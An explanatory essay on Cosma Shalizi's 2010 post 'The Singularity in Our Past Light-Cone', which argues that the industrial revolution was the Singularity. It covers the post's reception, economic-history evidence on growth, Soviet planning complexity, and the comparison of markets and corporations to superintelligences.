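# Cosma Shalizi's "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone"

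## What does the essay say, and why was it written?

The Singularity is a predicted moment when technology, usually through machines smarter than people, changes life beyond what anyone before it could foresee. Most people who use the word expect it in the coming decades. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post of about 250 words, Cosma Shalizi wrote that it had already happened. He identified it as the industrial revolution, which he said was over by the end of 1918, and wrote that it left behind vast inhuman systems, namely markets and bureaucracies.

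Shalizi is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. He has a doctorate in physics and worked for some years at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. His blog, Three-Toed Sloth, covers statistics, social science and his reading.

### The idea Shalizi was answering

By 2010, people used the word "singularity" for several different expectations. The oldest goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a remark he made in the 1950s, that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Vernor Vinge quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

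The idea of a superhuman intellect came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and the better one could do the same again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

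Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took over Good's runaway process and argued that it would end prediction, because all existing models of the world would fail at the Singularity. He also allowed for more routes to it than Good did. Computers might wake up, or large networks might do so together with their users; people might join themselves closely enough to computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered "superhumanity" the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk in July 2010, four months before Shalizi's post, Vinge rejected the comparison Shalizi was about to make. He said the Singularity would differ in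 kind from the Industrial Revolution, because the leading players after it would be more intelligent than we are.

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a coming period of change so fast and so deep that human life never returns to what it was. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade. If each decade of the twenty-first century is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, the century holds 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, which agrees with Kurzweil's figure of about 20,000. On his chart of milestones, the industrial revolution is one point among many, a little after printing and a little before the telephone.

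An exponential curve like this has no singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Kurzweil gives the standard example of a singularity, y = 1/x, where y grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero. A quantity that doubles every d years has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) after t years, which is finite for every t. Kurzweil acknowledges this and says the growth will look like a rupture only to people whose minds have stayed as they are. He expects most of the change to come through people merging with their machines.

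Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these views into three schools, which the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, identifies with Kurzweil (accelerating change), Vinge (the event horizon) and Good (the intelligence explosion). Kurzweil thinks his curves make the future easier to forecast, while Vinge thinks forecasting breaks down, and Good's loop could start without any smooth curve leading up to it. Shalizi's list of features overlaps in places with Kurzweil's and Vinge's views, and most of all with von Neumann's. It leaves out Good's self-improving machine, so anyone who thinks that machine is the whole point will object that Shalizi is writing about something else.

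### Reading the post

Shalizi often opens a post with an "attention conservation notice", which gives reasons not to read on. This one warns that the post is a "semi-crank pet notion" he had held for years, and that he was posting it because he had no new thoughts and Felix Gilman's novel *The Half-Made World* (2010) had reminded him of it. The novel is a fantasy of the American West in which two inhuman powers fight over a continent. One of them, the Line, is an industrial order of railways and functionaries that serves its own Engines. The Line clearly resembles the systems in the post, though Shalizi does not make the comparison explicit.

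Shalizi filed the post under three blog headings, "The Great Transformation", "Scientifiction and Fantastica" and "Modest Proposals". A month later he also filed *A Defense of Lotteries* (2010) under "Modest Proposals", introducing it as his own supply of knee-jerk contrarianism. So the tone of the post is half playful. Shalizi offers no data in it, and for most items his only argument is the word "Check".

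The "past light-cone" in the title is a term from relativity for the set of all events that could already have affected a given place and moment. Nothing travels faster than light, so a distant event can affect a place only after light has had time to get there. For events on Earth, the term effectively means "our past", with an emphasis on causes that have already reached us. The title may also be a physicist's joke, since the singularity at the beginning of the universe is in everyone's past, unlike the one ahead of a traveler who falls into a black hole.

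Shalizi begins by saying that the Singularity has already happened, and that people call it "the industrial revolution" or "the long nineteenth century". Historians start the long nineteenth century with the French Revolution of 1789 and usually end it at the outbreak of the First World War. Shalizi extends it to the end of the war without explaining why.

The essay then lists six features, each as a question answered "Check". Technology grew exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate far ahead. This combines Kurzweil's curve with the failure of foresight that Vinge describes. Human life changed on a massive and disorienting scale, including people's ecology, their mentality and how they organized society. Here Shalizi is close to von Neumann. Old limits of space and time fell away, which is much what Victorians themselves said about the railway and the telegraph.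 People also embraced the fusion of humanity with machines, which Kurzweil places in the future. Shalizi gives no example of this fusion, but "embrace" suggests that people welcomed it and did not merely undergo it.

The argument rests mostly on the next item, the creation of vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing. Such systems turn scattered information into decisions that no single member makes. Shalizi identifies them as "the self-regulating market system" and "modern bureaucracies", in companies as well as governments. "Self-regulating market" is the term of the economic historian Karl Polanyi, whose book *The Great Transformation* (1944) gave Shalizi's blog heading its name. Polanyi argued that nineteenth-century Britain tried something historically new when it let prices govern land, labor and money, and that the attempt damaged society until society moved to protect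 itself.

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Friedrich Nietzsche calls the state "the coldest of all cold monsters". Shalizi deliberately extends the phrase to the market. A commenter on Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* (2023) quotes a later review in which Shalizi wrote that a bureaucracy, or even a thoroughly democratic state, can be as much of a cold monster as the market. The straw dogs come from the fifth chapter of the *Tao Te Ching*, where heaven and earth treat all things as straw dogs, figures that people honored during a ritual and threw away afterward. The image conveys indifference without malice. In Shalizi's version, the systems treat everyone this way, including the clerks and traders whose minds and bodies make up those systems.

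The last feature is an "implacable drive" in these networks to expand and to draw more of the world into their sphere. Shalizi apologizes for the word "drive" but finds nothing better, since "agenda" and "purpose" would make the systems sound too human and hide how strange they are. He calls them "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", though they never stop calculating. He does not use the word "optimizers", meaning systems that search for the option scoring highest on some measure, though later readers often describe the post as being about them. He also does not call markets or bureaucracies superintelligent, and he leaves open how they process information and whether that amounts to a kind of intelligence.

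Shalizi then asks why science fiction keeps putting a "pale mirage" of the Singularity in the future when the real one is so visible in the past. He answers tentatively, with a "perhaps" and no evidence, by adapting an image from G. W. F. Hegel. In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, takes flight only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age when the age is ending. In Shalizi's version it is late afternoon, the owl has not yet flown, and people are dozing and dreaming of a day they only half saw. On this account, stories about a coming Singularity are a displaced memory of the one that already happened.

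The original post also contained links, which The New Atlantis called "important" and directed its readers to the post to find. Plain-text reprints, such as the one in Brad DeLong's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), omit the links, so their readers see Shalizi's allusions without any links he attached to them.

### The first readers

The Dish's *The Singularity Has Already Happened* (2010) excerpted the post on December 3, five days after it appeared. Shalizi's list of replies eventually reached 25 entries, including a 2013 item in the journal *International Studies Quarterly*. In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason approved of nearly everything in the post, but would have written "Capital" instead of "self-regulating market system". Both The Dish and Mason stopped quoting before the parenthesis about intelligence, which contains Shalizi's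 main qualification.

Most of the early discussion was about fiction. On December 5 the science-fiction editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden quoted the entire post in *Awaiting the owl* (2010) and connected it to a running argument over steampunk, the genre that builds fantastic machines out of Victorian technology. He suggested that a nineteenth-century Singularity might explain why science fiction and fantasy keep going back to that period "like a dog to its bone". He added Nietzsche's aphorism that the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph are premises whose thousand-year conclusion nobody has yet dared to draw. Shalizi called the quotation perfect, and it supports his argument by showing that a writer of the period already felt its consequences could not yet be seen. A commenter who signed as ajay explained steampunk differently, saying that nobody today can feel the shock of a first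 telephone call to America, so novelists exaggerate the machines until a modern reader feels something like what a Victorian felt.

AI came up mainly in a correction by the novelist Charles Stross, who said under the same post that Vinge's Singularity was a single event, the arrival of a human-equivalent AI that can repeatedly upgrade itself. That summary is closer to Good's idea, since Vinge's 1993 essay also allowed for routes through networks, interfaces and biology.

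Henry Farrell, a political scientist, extended the argument on December 8 in *The Goggles Do Nothing* (Farrell, 2010). He traced science fiction back to the "condition of England" novels of the nineteenth century, in which the fortunes of a few characters stand for what is happening to a whole society. Science fiction about the Victorians therefore returns to the genre's origins. His best example was *The Difference Engine*, by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, set in a Britain where mechanical computers worked. Farrell called it arguably a Singularity novel, in which the Singularity is the birth of one of Shalizi's cold monsters. He was impatient with newer steampunk, and complained that Cherie Priest had invented a longer American Civil War to justify the tanks and goggles, whereas Gibson and Sterling had used the machines to think about social change. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst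 us* (2023) describes how Farrell and Shalizi later applied Shalizi's argument to language models.

On the same day, the writer Peter Frase also compared social science with science fiction. In *Social Science Fiction*, Frase (2010) proposed that social science works from particular facts toward general forces, while science fiction starts with general forces and imagines particular events that could follow from them. He compared an imagined world to a single prediction from a fitted statistical model, shaped partly by the model and partly by chance. Frase also borrowed from Stross the idea that a technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Top travel speeds, for instance, rose fastest between 1920 and 1950 and leveled off after 1970. Shalizi places the singularity in the past, which fits an S-curve better than an exponential because a transformation that follows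 an S-curve can end. However, the steep rise in travel speeds came after 1918.

Shalizi was surprised by the attention and wrote a follow-up on December 9, *These seeming anchorages are themselves but floating seaweed* (Shalizi 2010). It quotes at length from *Thought and Change*, a 1960s book by the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who was looking for something firm on which to rest liberal values. People have tried to anchor their values in what humans desire, in human nature, or in some purpose built into the world. Gellner argued that all of these fail because each treats as fixed something that people can now alter, and a variable cannot fix the value of other variables. The problem had always existed in theory, but it did little harm while human needs changed slowly and nobody controlled them. Gellner thought the resulting vertigo was healthy, and that H. G. Wells had it but science fiction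 had lost it by Gellner's own day, having become routine. He derived one overriding value, liberty, from the openness itself. By liberty he meant keeping possibilities open for individuals and for whole societies.

Shalizi writes that by 1848 at the latest, it was clear that scientific knowledge and the power it brings had greatly widened the range of possible societies. "How then should we live?" became a practical question because people had a steadily growing power to change themselves. He considers this question central to the best science fiction, though he cheerfully admits that he also enjoys the formulaic kind. Farrell (2010) responded within hours in *More on Sociology and Science Fiction*, pairing the passage with novelist Paul McAuley's complaint that the genre had retreated into comfortable daydreams in which single heroes still steer history.

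The two posts are in tension. On November 28 Shalizi described people as disposable to systems that none of them controls, but eleven days later he wrote that "we" have the power to remake ourselves. He remarks that Gellner's first person plural sounds complacent today, then uses it himself without saying how people living inside these systems would come to exercise that power together.

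## Was the industrial revolution a Singularity?

Economists and historians have figures for most of Shalizi's checklist. Their figures support the first three features fairly well and the fusion of people with machines only in a loose sense. They give little support to 1918 as the closing date.

### The first four features

The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the work behind that year's economics award, reports that income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between 1300 and 1700, even though those centuries brought the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Over the past 200 years it has grown by about 1.5% a year. Since 1.015^200 is about 20, income per person there is now roughly twenty times what it was two centuries ago. Growth at a steady rate is exponential, as Shalizi's first feature requires.

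Income measures technology only indirectly. The number of scientific journals is a closer measure. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson notes that this number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

The growth was also hard to foresee. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would keep absorbing any gain in the food supply. His argument described the past well and continued to hold for some time. In his later book *Slouching Towards Utopia*, the economic historian Brad DeLong writes that living standards in the global North scarcely doubled in the 120 years after 1750, because population growth used up the benefits of expansion. After that, incomes grew faster than population, and Malthus's extrapolation failed.

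DeLong made the fullest case for the second feature, the transformation of human life, in his 2013 essay on Shalizi's post. In every earlier age most people farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug or built. In the richest cities only a small and shrinking minority now do such work, and most people teach, nurse, entertain or organize one another. DeLong also argues that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so a historian had to look at perhaps 500 years to see it develop. From about 1750, economic change drove the history of each century. However, DeLong is describing the richest places. When he wrote, only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries where average income exceeded $20,000.

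Travel times give evidence on the third feature, the conquest of distance. According to *Turnpikes in Great Britain and Travel Hours from London*, the journey from London to Edinburgh took 12 days in 1750 and 4 in 1800, so the biggest proportional gain on some routes may have come from better roads, before any railway. Charles Harper's coaching history, *Stage-coach and Mail in Days of Yore*, reports that the mail coach from London to Glasgow took 57 hours in 1812, at about seven miles an hour, and 42 hours in 1836. When Harper wrote, at the start of the twentieth century, the fastest train took eight hours.

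Messages sped up more abruptly. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) studied the Atlantic telegraph cable, which opened on July 28, 1866. News had taken 7 to 15 days to cross by steamship, and with the cable it took one. Merchants could not have planned for this, because after ten years of failures it was unclear whether a cable would ever work. Steinwender compared daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool and found that the gap between them shrank and became steadier, while exports rose. She estimates the gain at about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. The cable overcame distance only for news, since the cotton still went by ship.

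Fusion with machines is the weakest of the four. DeLong's essay comes closest to it in observing that the remaining farmers, miners and factory workers mostly control machines, and increasingly program robots. A mill hand had to keep pace with a loom, but only during working hours. Such ties to machines are far looser than the merger Kurzweil expects, and Shalizi's wording leaves unclear which of the two he would count.

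The evidence for the 1918 end date is weaker than the evidence for the features. DeLong divides the period since 1750 into a stage that opened up the possibilities, from 1750 to 1870, and a stage that set the patterns for the future, from 1870 to 2010. Shalizi's end date falls about a third of the way through the second stage. In a later introduction to the essay, DeLong dates "the real singularity" from 1776 to 1914, which is closer to Shalizi's dating, but he does not reconcile this with his two stages. The income figures also suggest a later end date. At a steady 1.5% a year from 1820, income reaches 4.3 times its starting level in 1918 and 19.6 times in 2020, so more than four fifths of the increase comes after 1918. Shalizi could answer that the break was the arrival of steady growth, which has continued ever since. That answer works for Britain but not for China and most of the rest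 of the world, which industrialized later.

### What the checklist leaves out

None of Shalizi's six features requires self-upgrading AI, which Charles Stross equated with the Singularity in a comment on Nielsen Hayden's post. Stross ranked the arrival of such an AI with the emergence of DNA and of animals with tools and language, because humanity would no longer be "in the driving seat of change." He doubted that anyone would build one, since he saw no economic use for a machine that would rather watch the Super Bowl than work.

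Whether the industrial revolution was a Singularity therefore depends on the criteria, so Stross and Shalizi could disagree about it even if they agreed on every fact about the nineteenth century. On DeLong's evidence, it meets von Neumann's criterion, a break in human affairs. It doesn't meet Vinge's, because the engineers of 1918 were no more intelligent than those of 1750, or Good's, because people still designed the machines.

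Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who reprinted the post at The New Atlantis, admired it but raised a different objection, that a Singularity people can debate or fail to notice is not the one its "worshippers" hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all", he wrote, using the theologians' word for the final event of history. Earl Cooley III, another of Nielsen Hayden's commenters, made much the same complaint, pointing out that he was neither a god nor a puddle of gray nanogoo.

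People at the time noticed that something enormous was happening. In a passage on Victorian Web, the historian Thomas Macaulay wrote that seventeenth-century Londoners were for practical purposes farther from Reading than his own contemporaries were from Edinburgh. The Times of London found nothing since Columbus comparable to the Atlantic cable, according to The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001). But Macaulay thought of faster travel as an improvement to mankind, and the Times was celebrating. Neither thought that history had reached its end. Jacobs is right that believers in a coming Singularity would not accept the industrial revolution as what they were waiting for, but an event can be a complete break with the past without fulfilling anyone's hopes.

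Stross cares about a self-upgrading AI because people would lose control of what happens next. Shalizi's best reply is that his fifth and sixth features describe such a loss, with markets and bureaucracies in place of the AI. He can also point to a loop that resembles Good's. According to the Nobel Prize account of his research, Joel Mokyr, one of the 2025 laureates, divides useful knowledge into knowing why something works and knowing how to make it work. Before the industrial revolution the two developed separately, so inventions did not lead to further inventions. Then each began to advance the other in a "self-generating process". For example, insights into air pressure and vacuums improved the steam engine, and an understanding of how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron improved steel.

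So the nineteenth century had a process that improved its own means of improvement. But it worked through scientists, artisans and engineers, who did not become any cleverer as it went on. Good's machine would differ because each round of improvement would raise the intelligence available for the next.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity y grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size (dy/dt = ky), and hyperbolically when that rate is proportional to the square of its size (dy/dt = ky²). Starting from y = 1, exponential growth gives y = e^(kt) and hyperbolic growth gives y = 1/(1 − kt). With k = 0.01 and time in years, both start out growing at 1% a year.

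| Years | Exponential, e^(0.01t) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − 0.01t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 69 years forever. The hyperbolic one takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second, 12.5 the third, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so it doubles infinitely many times in a century.

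*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how a self-improving AI could turn exponential growth into growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Let A be the level of AI and I the intelligence of the engineers who develop it. While the engineers are human, I stays fixed and dA = kIA dt, so A grows exponentially. Once the AI surpasses the engineers and replaces them, A takes the place of I and the equation becomes dA = kA² dt. Kendiukhov supposes that machines start 100 times below human level and double in performance every 18 months. They reach human level after about ten years, and the formula reaches infinity about two years later. This result depends heavily on the assumption that progress is proportional to the engineer's intelligence. If progress rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, growth is still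 faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Kendiukhov also accepts that no real quantity can become infinite, and treats the result as a sign of a change of regime.

The industrial revolution was not a singularity by this standard, because growth of 1.5% a year is exponential, and Shalizi himself uses the word "exponential". Kurzweil's curve fails the same test, so the objection applies to the most popular version of the future Singularity as much as to Shalizi's past one.

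Some economists do see hyperbolic growth over a much longer span of history. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the larger output supports more people, so growth leads to faster growth. David Roodman's study of long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy builds on this reasoning, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy. If that is correct, the industrial revolution was the part of a very old curve where growth became fast enough for people to notice, rather than a separate event.

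Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the data behind this claim. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found very little evidence that this continued an older trend. Most premodern figures are guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in the best-known paper, by the economist Michael Kremer, come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running trend, and he concluded that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than people had supposed.

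Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that bad data cannot favor either side. The figures after 1500 are the most reliable, and they show continuous acceleration. He also thought that a model with separate jumps has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky still considers accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. Garfinkel's reading fits Shalizi's argument better because it makes the industrial revolution a distinct event. But the large doubt about ancient growth mainly removes an argument against Shalizi and adds little evidence for him.

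### One jump or several

A past Singularity need not be the only one. Evan, a commenter on Nielsen Hayden's post, preferred the term "phase change" and pointed out that water goes through two as it warms from 200 to 400 kelvin, first melting and then boiling. Human history could easily have had dozens of such changes.

Hanson had already given this idea a mathematical form. He took DeLong's estimates of total world output, replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, and fitted a series of exponential "growth modes" to two million years of history. In the farming era, total output grew mostly because population did. In one version, Hanson added the modes together. In the other, which he prefers, old and new modes can complement or replace each other, so a transition can be slow or sudden.

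| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, preferred model | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions had average errors below 2%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The simple sum matches Shalizi's chronology quite closely, with an odd in-between period from 1730 to 1903 and steady industrial growth afterward. Hanson thought this extra mode appeared only because the transition was too gradual for a simple sum to describe. In his preferred model, the transition is only half complete in 2020, a century after Shalizi says it ended.

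In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for a general audience, Hanson rounded the doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years and called the industrial revolution "an event worthy of the name 'singularity.'" He gave the same name to the arrival of farming. His view supports Shalizi's main claim and doesn't depend on a superhuman mind. But it also undermines how Shalizi uses that claim, because if there have been two such jumps, there may be a third. Farming sped growth up about 250 times and industry about 60 times. Hanson expected a similar jump to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. He thought the most likely cause would be machines that were cheap to copy and could do most mental work as well as people, even if they were no smarter, since human time and attention are scarce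 everywhere in the economy.

Two earlier jumps are a very small sample for predicting a third, so the case for another must rest mainly on what AI might do. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy found a plausible economic perspective on which sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth. The Nobel account is more cautious. Drawing on Mokyr's work, it suggests that AI could strengthen the feedback between knowing why things work and knowing how to make them work, which would speed up the same process of accumulating useful knowledge that was underway in the nineteenth century.

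Despite his agreement with Shalizi, J. W. Mason thought the process was running down. He wrote in 2010 that technological innovation had been slower over the past half-century than in any 50-year period since the end of the eighteenth century, "by any reasonable metric", but he named no metric. The Nobel account also describes a fall in growth in recent decades and suggests that a few dominant companies may be partly to blame. Hanson found fairly steady growth in world output from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of acceleration. A slowdown would fit the idea of a Singularity that ended, but Mason's dates do not fit an end in 1918, because on his account innovation stayed fast until about 1960. His claim also does not cover the AI systems built since 2010.

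Scholars of international relations also took up the question. Buzan and Lawson, in *The global transformation*, argued that their discipline had neglected the nineteenth century, when industrialization and the building of modern states recast the international order. Musgrave and Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, the journal article on Shalizi's list of replies, agreed that scholars should draw on more of history but doubted that the nineteenth century's lessons were obvious. The period may have been an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centers of power. Or it may have been a Singularity, in which industrial takeoff permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another. In both cases it could be a poor guide to the present, because its conditions either disappeared or changed how later politics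 worked.

The two descriptions can both be true. China's rise is undoing Europe's temporary lead, and China is rising by industrializing, which spreads the transformation further. In a second article, *The global transformation*, Musgrave and Nexon (2016) complained that Buzan and Lawson had no explicit theory of change and asked for a causal explanation of why the century was so unusual. Shalizi's post has the same gap, because it lists what happened without explaining why. Mokyr's feedback between science and craft could explain the growth, but not why markets and bureaucracies grew along with it.

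## Are markets and bureaucracies a kind of superintelligence?

Markets and bureaucracies let millions of strangers coordinate, although none of them knows enough to direct the whole. Industrial growth made that ability much more valuable, which may partly explain why both systems grew with it. The last two features on Shalizi's list concern how these systems process information and why they keep expanding. He does not go as far as calling them superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Other writers have made nearly the same claim about corporations.

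### Prices and categories

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin to explain how a market processes information. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a tin mine closes. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm on another continent doesn't need to know why, because the higher price is reason enough to use less tin. Some firms switch to a substitute, which raises the substitute's price, so its other users economize too. The adjustment spreads across the economy even though hardly anyone taking part knows the cause. Each buyer only has to compare the price with what the tin is worth to them.

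Bureaucracies rely on categories. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how little early modern rulers knew about their subjects. Measures differed from village to village, local custom governed who could use which land, and many people had no fixed surname. Officials in a distant capital could not easily tax or conscript these people. States therefore imposed permanent surnames, standard units, and maps that assigned each plot to an owner. Scott called the result "legibility". A clerk in a legible society can put a person in a category and apply that category's rule without knowing anything else about them.

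Categories can also change what they describe. Scott's opening example is German scientific forestry, which treated a forest as a quantity of salable timber. Foresters then planted forests to fit that measure, with a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and disrupted soil life that their timber tables left out.

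In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi describe prices and official categories as coarse-grainings, summaries that drop most of the detail so that people can handle complexity. Animals use them too. Macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough record of who would beat whom, so no macaque has to remember every fight. Gossip serves a similar purpose in a village, but it can't cover millions of people. Farrell and Shalizi build on Herbert Simon, who studied both organizations and AI. Simon held that people have too little mental capacity to find the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough and build institutions to extend what they can do.

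Coarse-graining also explains the "straw dogs" in Shalizi's post. A buyer who sees only the price of tin cannot respond to conditions in the mine, and an official who sees only a category cannot respond to what makes a case unusual. Their decisions can hurt people badly even if no one wishes them harm.

### Expansion without a purpose

Shalizi chose the word "drive" over "purpose". He and Farrell later wrote that markets and bureaucracies lack anything that could reasonably count as intentionality, though people have often treated them as agents with good or evil aims. But Shalizi doesn't explain in the 2010 post what produces the expansion.

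Selection could fill an industry with expanding firms even if nobody aimed at that result. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that happen to make profits survive and the others disappear, whatever their owners intended. Suppose that 1% of an industry's capital belongs to firms that reinvest heavily and grow by 5% a year, while the rest belongs to firms that grow by 2%. The fast growers will hold about 15% of the industry's capital after a century and 77% after two, even if no firm changes its policy.

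States went through something similar. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. War favored rulers who could raise money and soldiers. They needed officials to do this, so even rulers who disliked bureaucracy had to adopt it to keep up with their neighbors.

Selection explains less about the market system as a whole, because selection needs a population of competitors and there is only one world market. That market expanded through people pursuing their own purposes, such as merchants looking for customers. Karl Polanyi, from whom Shalizi took the phrase "self-regulating market", insisted that governments had built free markets deliberately, writing that "laissez-faire was planned". Shalizi can accept this, since the purposes belonged to merchants and ministers and not to the market itself. But Polanyi's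 claim is harder to reconcile with Shalizi's word "implacable", because parliaments can restrict markets as well as extend them.

### Do these systems optimize anything?

Many readers describe the systems in Shalizi's post as optimizers. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that non-human optimizers form a natural category, since evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), published eighteen months after the Singularity post, had already given reasons to doubt that capitalism optimizes for money.

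The essay responds to *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan an economy using linear programming, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had pioneered. The planners choose the quantities x₁, …, xₙ of every good to maximize a weighted sum, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, within the limits of the available labor, materials and machines. Each weight is the worth of a good relative to the others.

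Shalizi asked how long the calculation would take. The best upper bound he knew of on the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to (m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If m grows in step with n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

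The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. But a plan has to treat a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow as different goods, because moving coats between cities requires transport. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and a single plan takes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a less exact answer hardly helps, because the computing time depends on the allowed error only through its logarithm. Calculating only prices and letting people trade at them wouldn't help either, because finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

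The thousand-year figure depends on the algorithm. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.4. Starting from the same one second, it would take about six months, although it relies on ways of multiplying matrices that are too cumbersome for real computers. Shalizi expected the limits to move, and wrote in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that the obstacles are a matter of scale, not principle, and that planning works when the problem is small enough, the data are good and the goal is clear.

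Planning a real economy is also harder than solving a linear program, because some costs are fixed. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs nearly as much empty as full. No general-purpose algorithm handles such costs efficiently at large scale.

A market can work because it solves an easier problem than the planners' one. Suppose programmers split the planners' calculation among many processors and let each ignore most of its effects on the others. Shalizi points out that each processor would then resemble a firm, and the mismatches between them would resemble the disorder of a market. Prices reduce these mismatches without removing them. He cites work by Rob Axtell showing that trade between pairs of people can come close to an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only as n². A thousandfold increase in n then takes a million times more work, far less than the 30 billion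 times more that the planners' problem would take. But the equilibrium depends on who happened to trade with whom and when, so the market reaches one of many workable answers, not necessarily the best.

It is also unclear what a whole economy would maximize. A firm can aim at profit, at least in principle, though Shalizi adds that getting a firm to act like a single agent is an achievement of "organizational social engineering". Profit cannot be the goal of the whole economy, because money is a claim on goods that other people produce, and an economy gains nothing by piling up claims on itself. Markets respond to demand backed by money. Shalizi writes that they rank the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor and, at the extreme, let people starve. He blames this on gross inequality, not on exchange itself.

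Calling a real market an optimizer is a loose approximation, and Shalizi's phrase "ceaselessly calculating" is more accurate. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that under ideal conditions a market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. If people have the same tastes, the richest get the largest weights, which fits Shalizi's view of whose wishes count. But the theorem's conditions rule out fixed costs, which are everywhere in a modern economy.

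### Corporations as misaligned superintelligences

Several writers have made the bolder claim that corporations are already artificial minds with goals that conflict with ours. There is no evidence that they took the idea from Shalizi, and it is much older than his post. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes compared corporations to worms in the entrails of the state.

Charles Stross published *Invaders from Mars* in December 2010, the month he disputed Shalizi's use of the word "Singularity". He described corporations as hive organisms, made up of workers who come and go, that pursue growth and profit and avoid pain such as lawsuits or a falling share price. He suggested that people live in the aftermath of an alien invasion. A related idea of Stross's, as the blogger Tim Boucher summarizes it, is that corporations are "already slow-motion AIs". The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) considered the risk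 of a robot takeover very small, but argued that humans already share the planet with a second kind of intelligent being, the corporation, and need to work out its rights and responsibilities.

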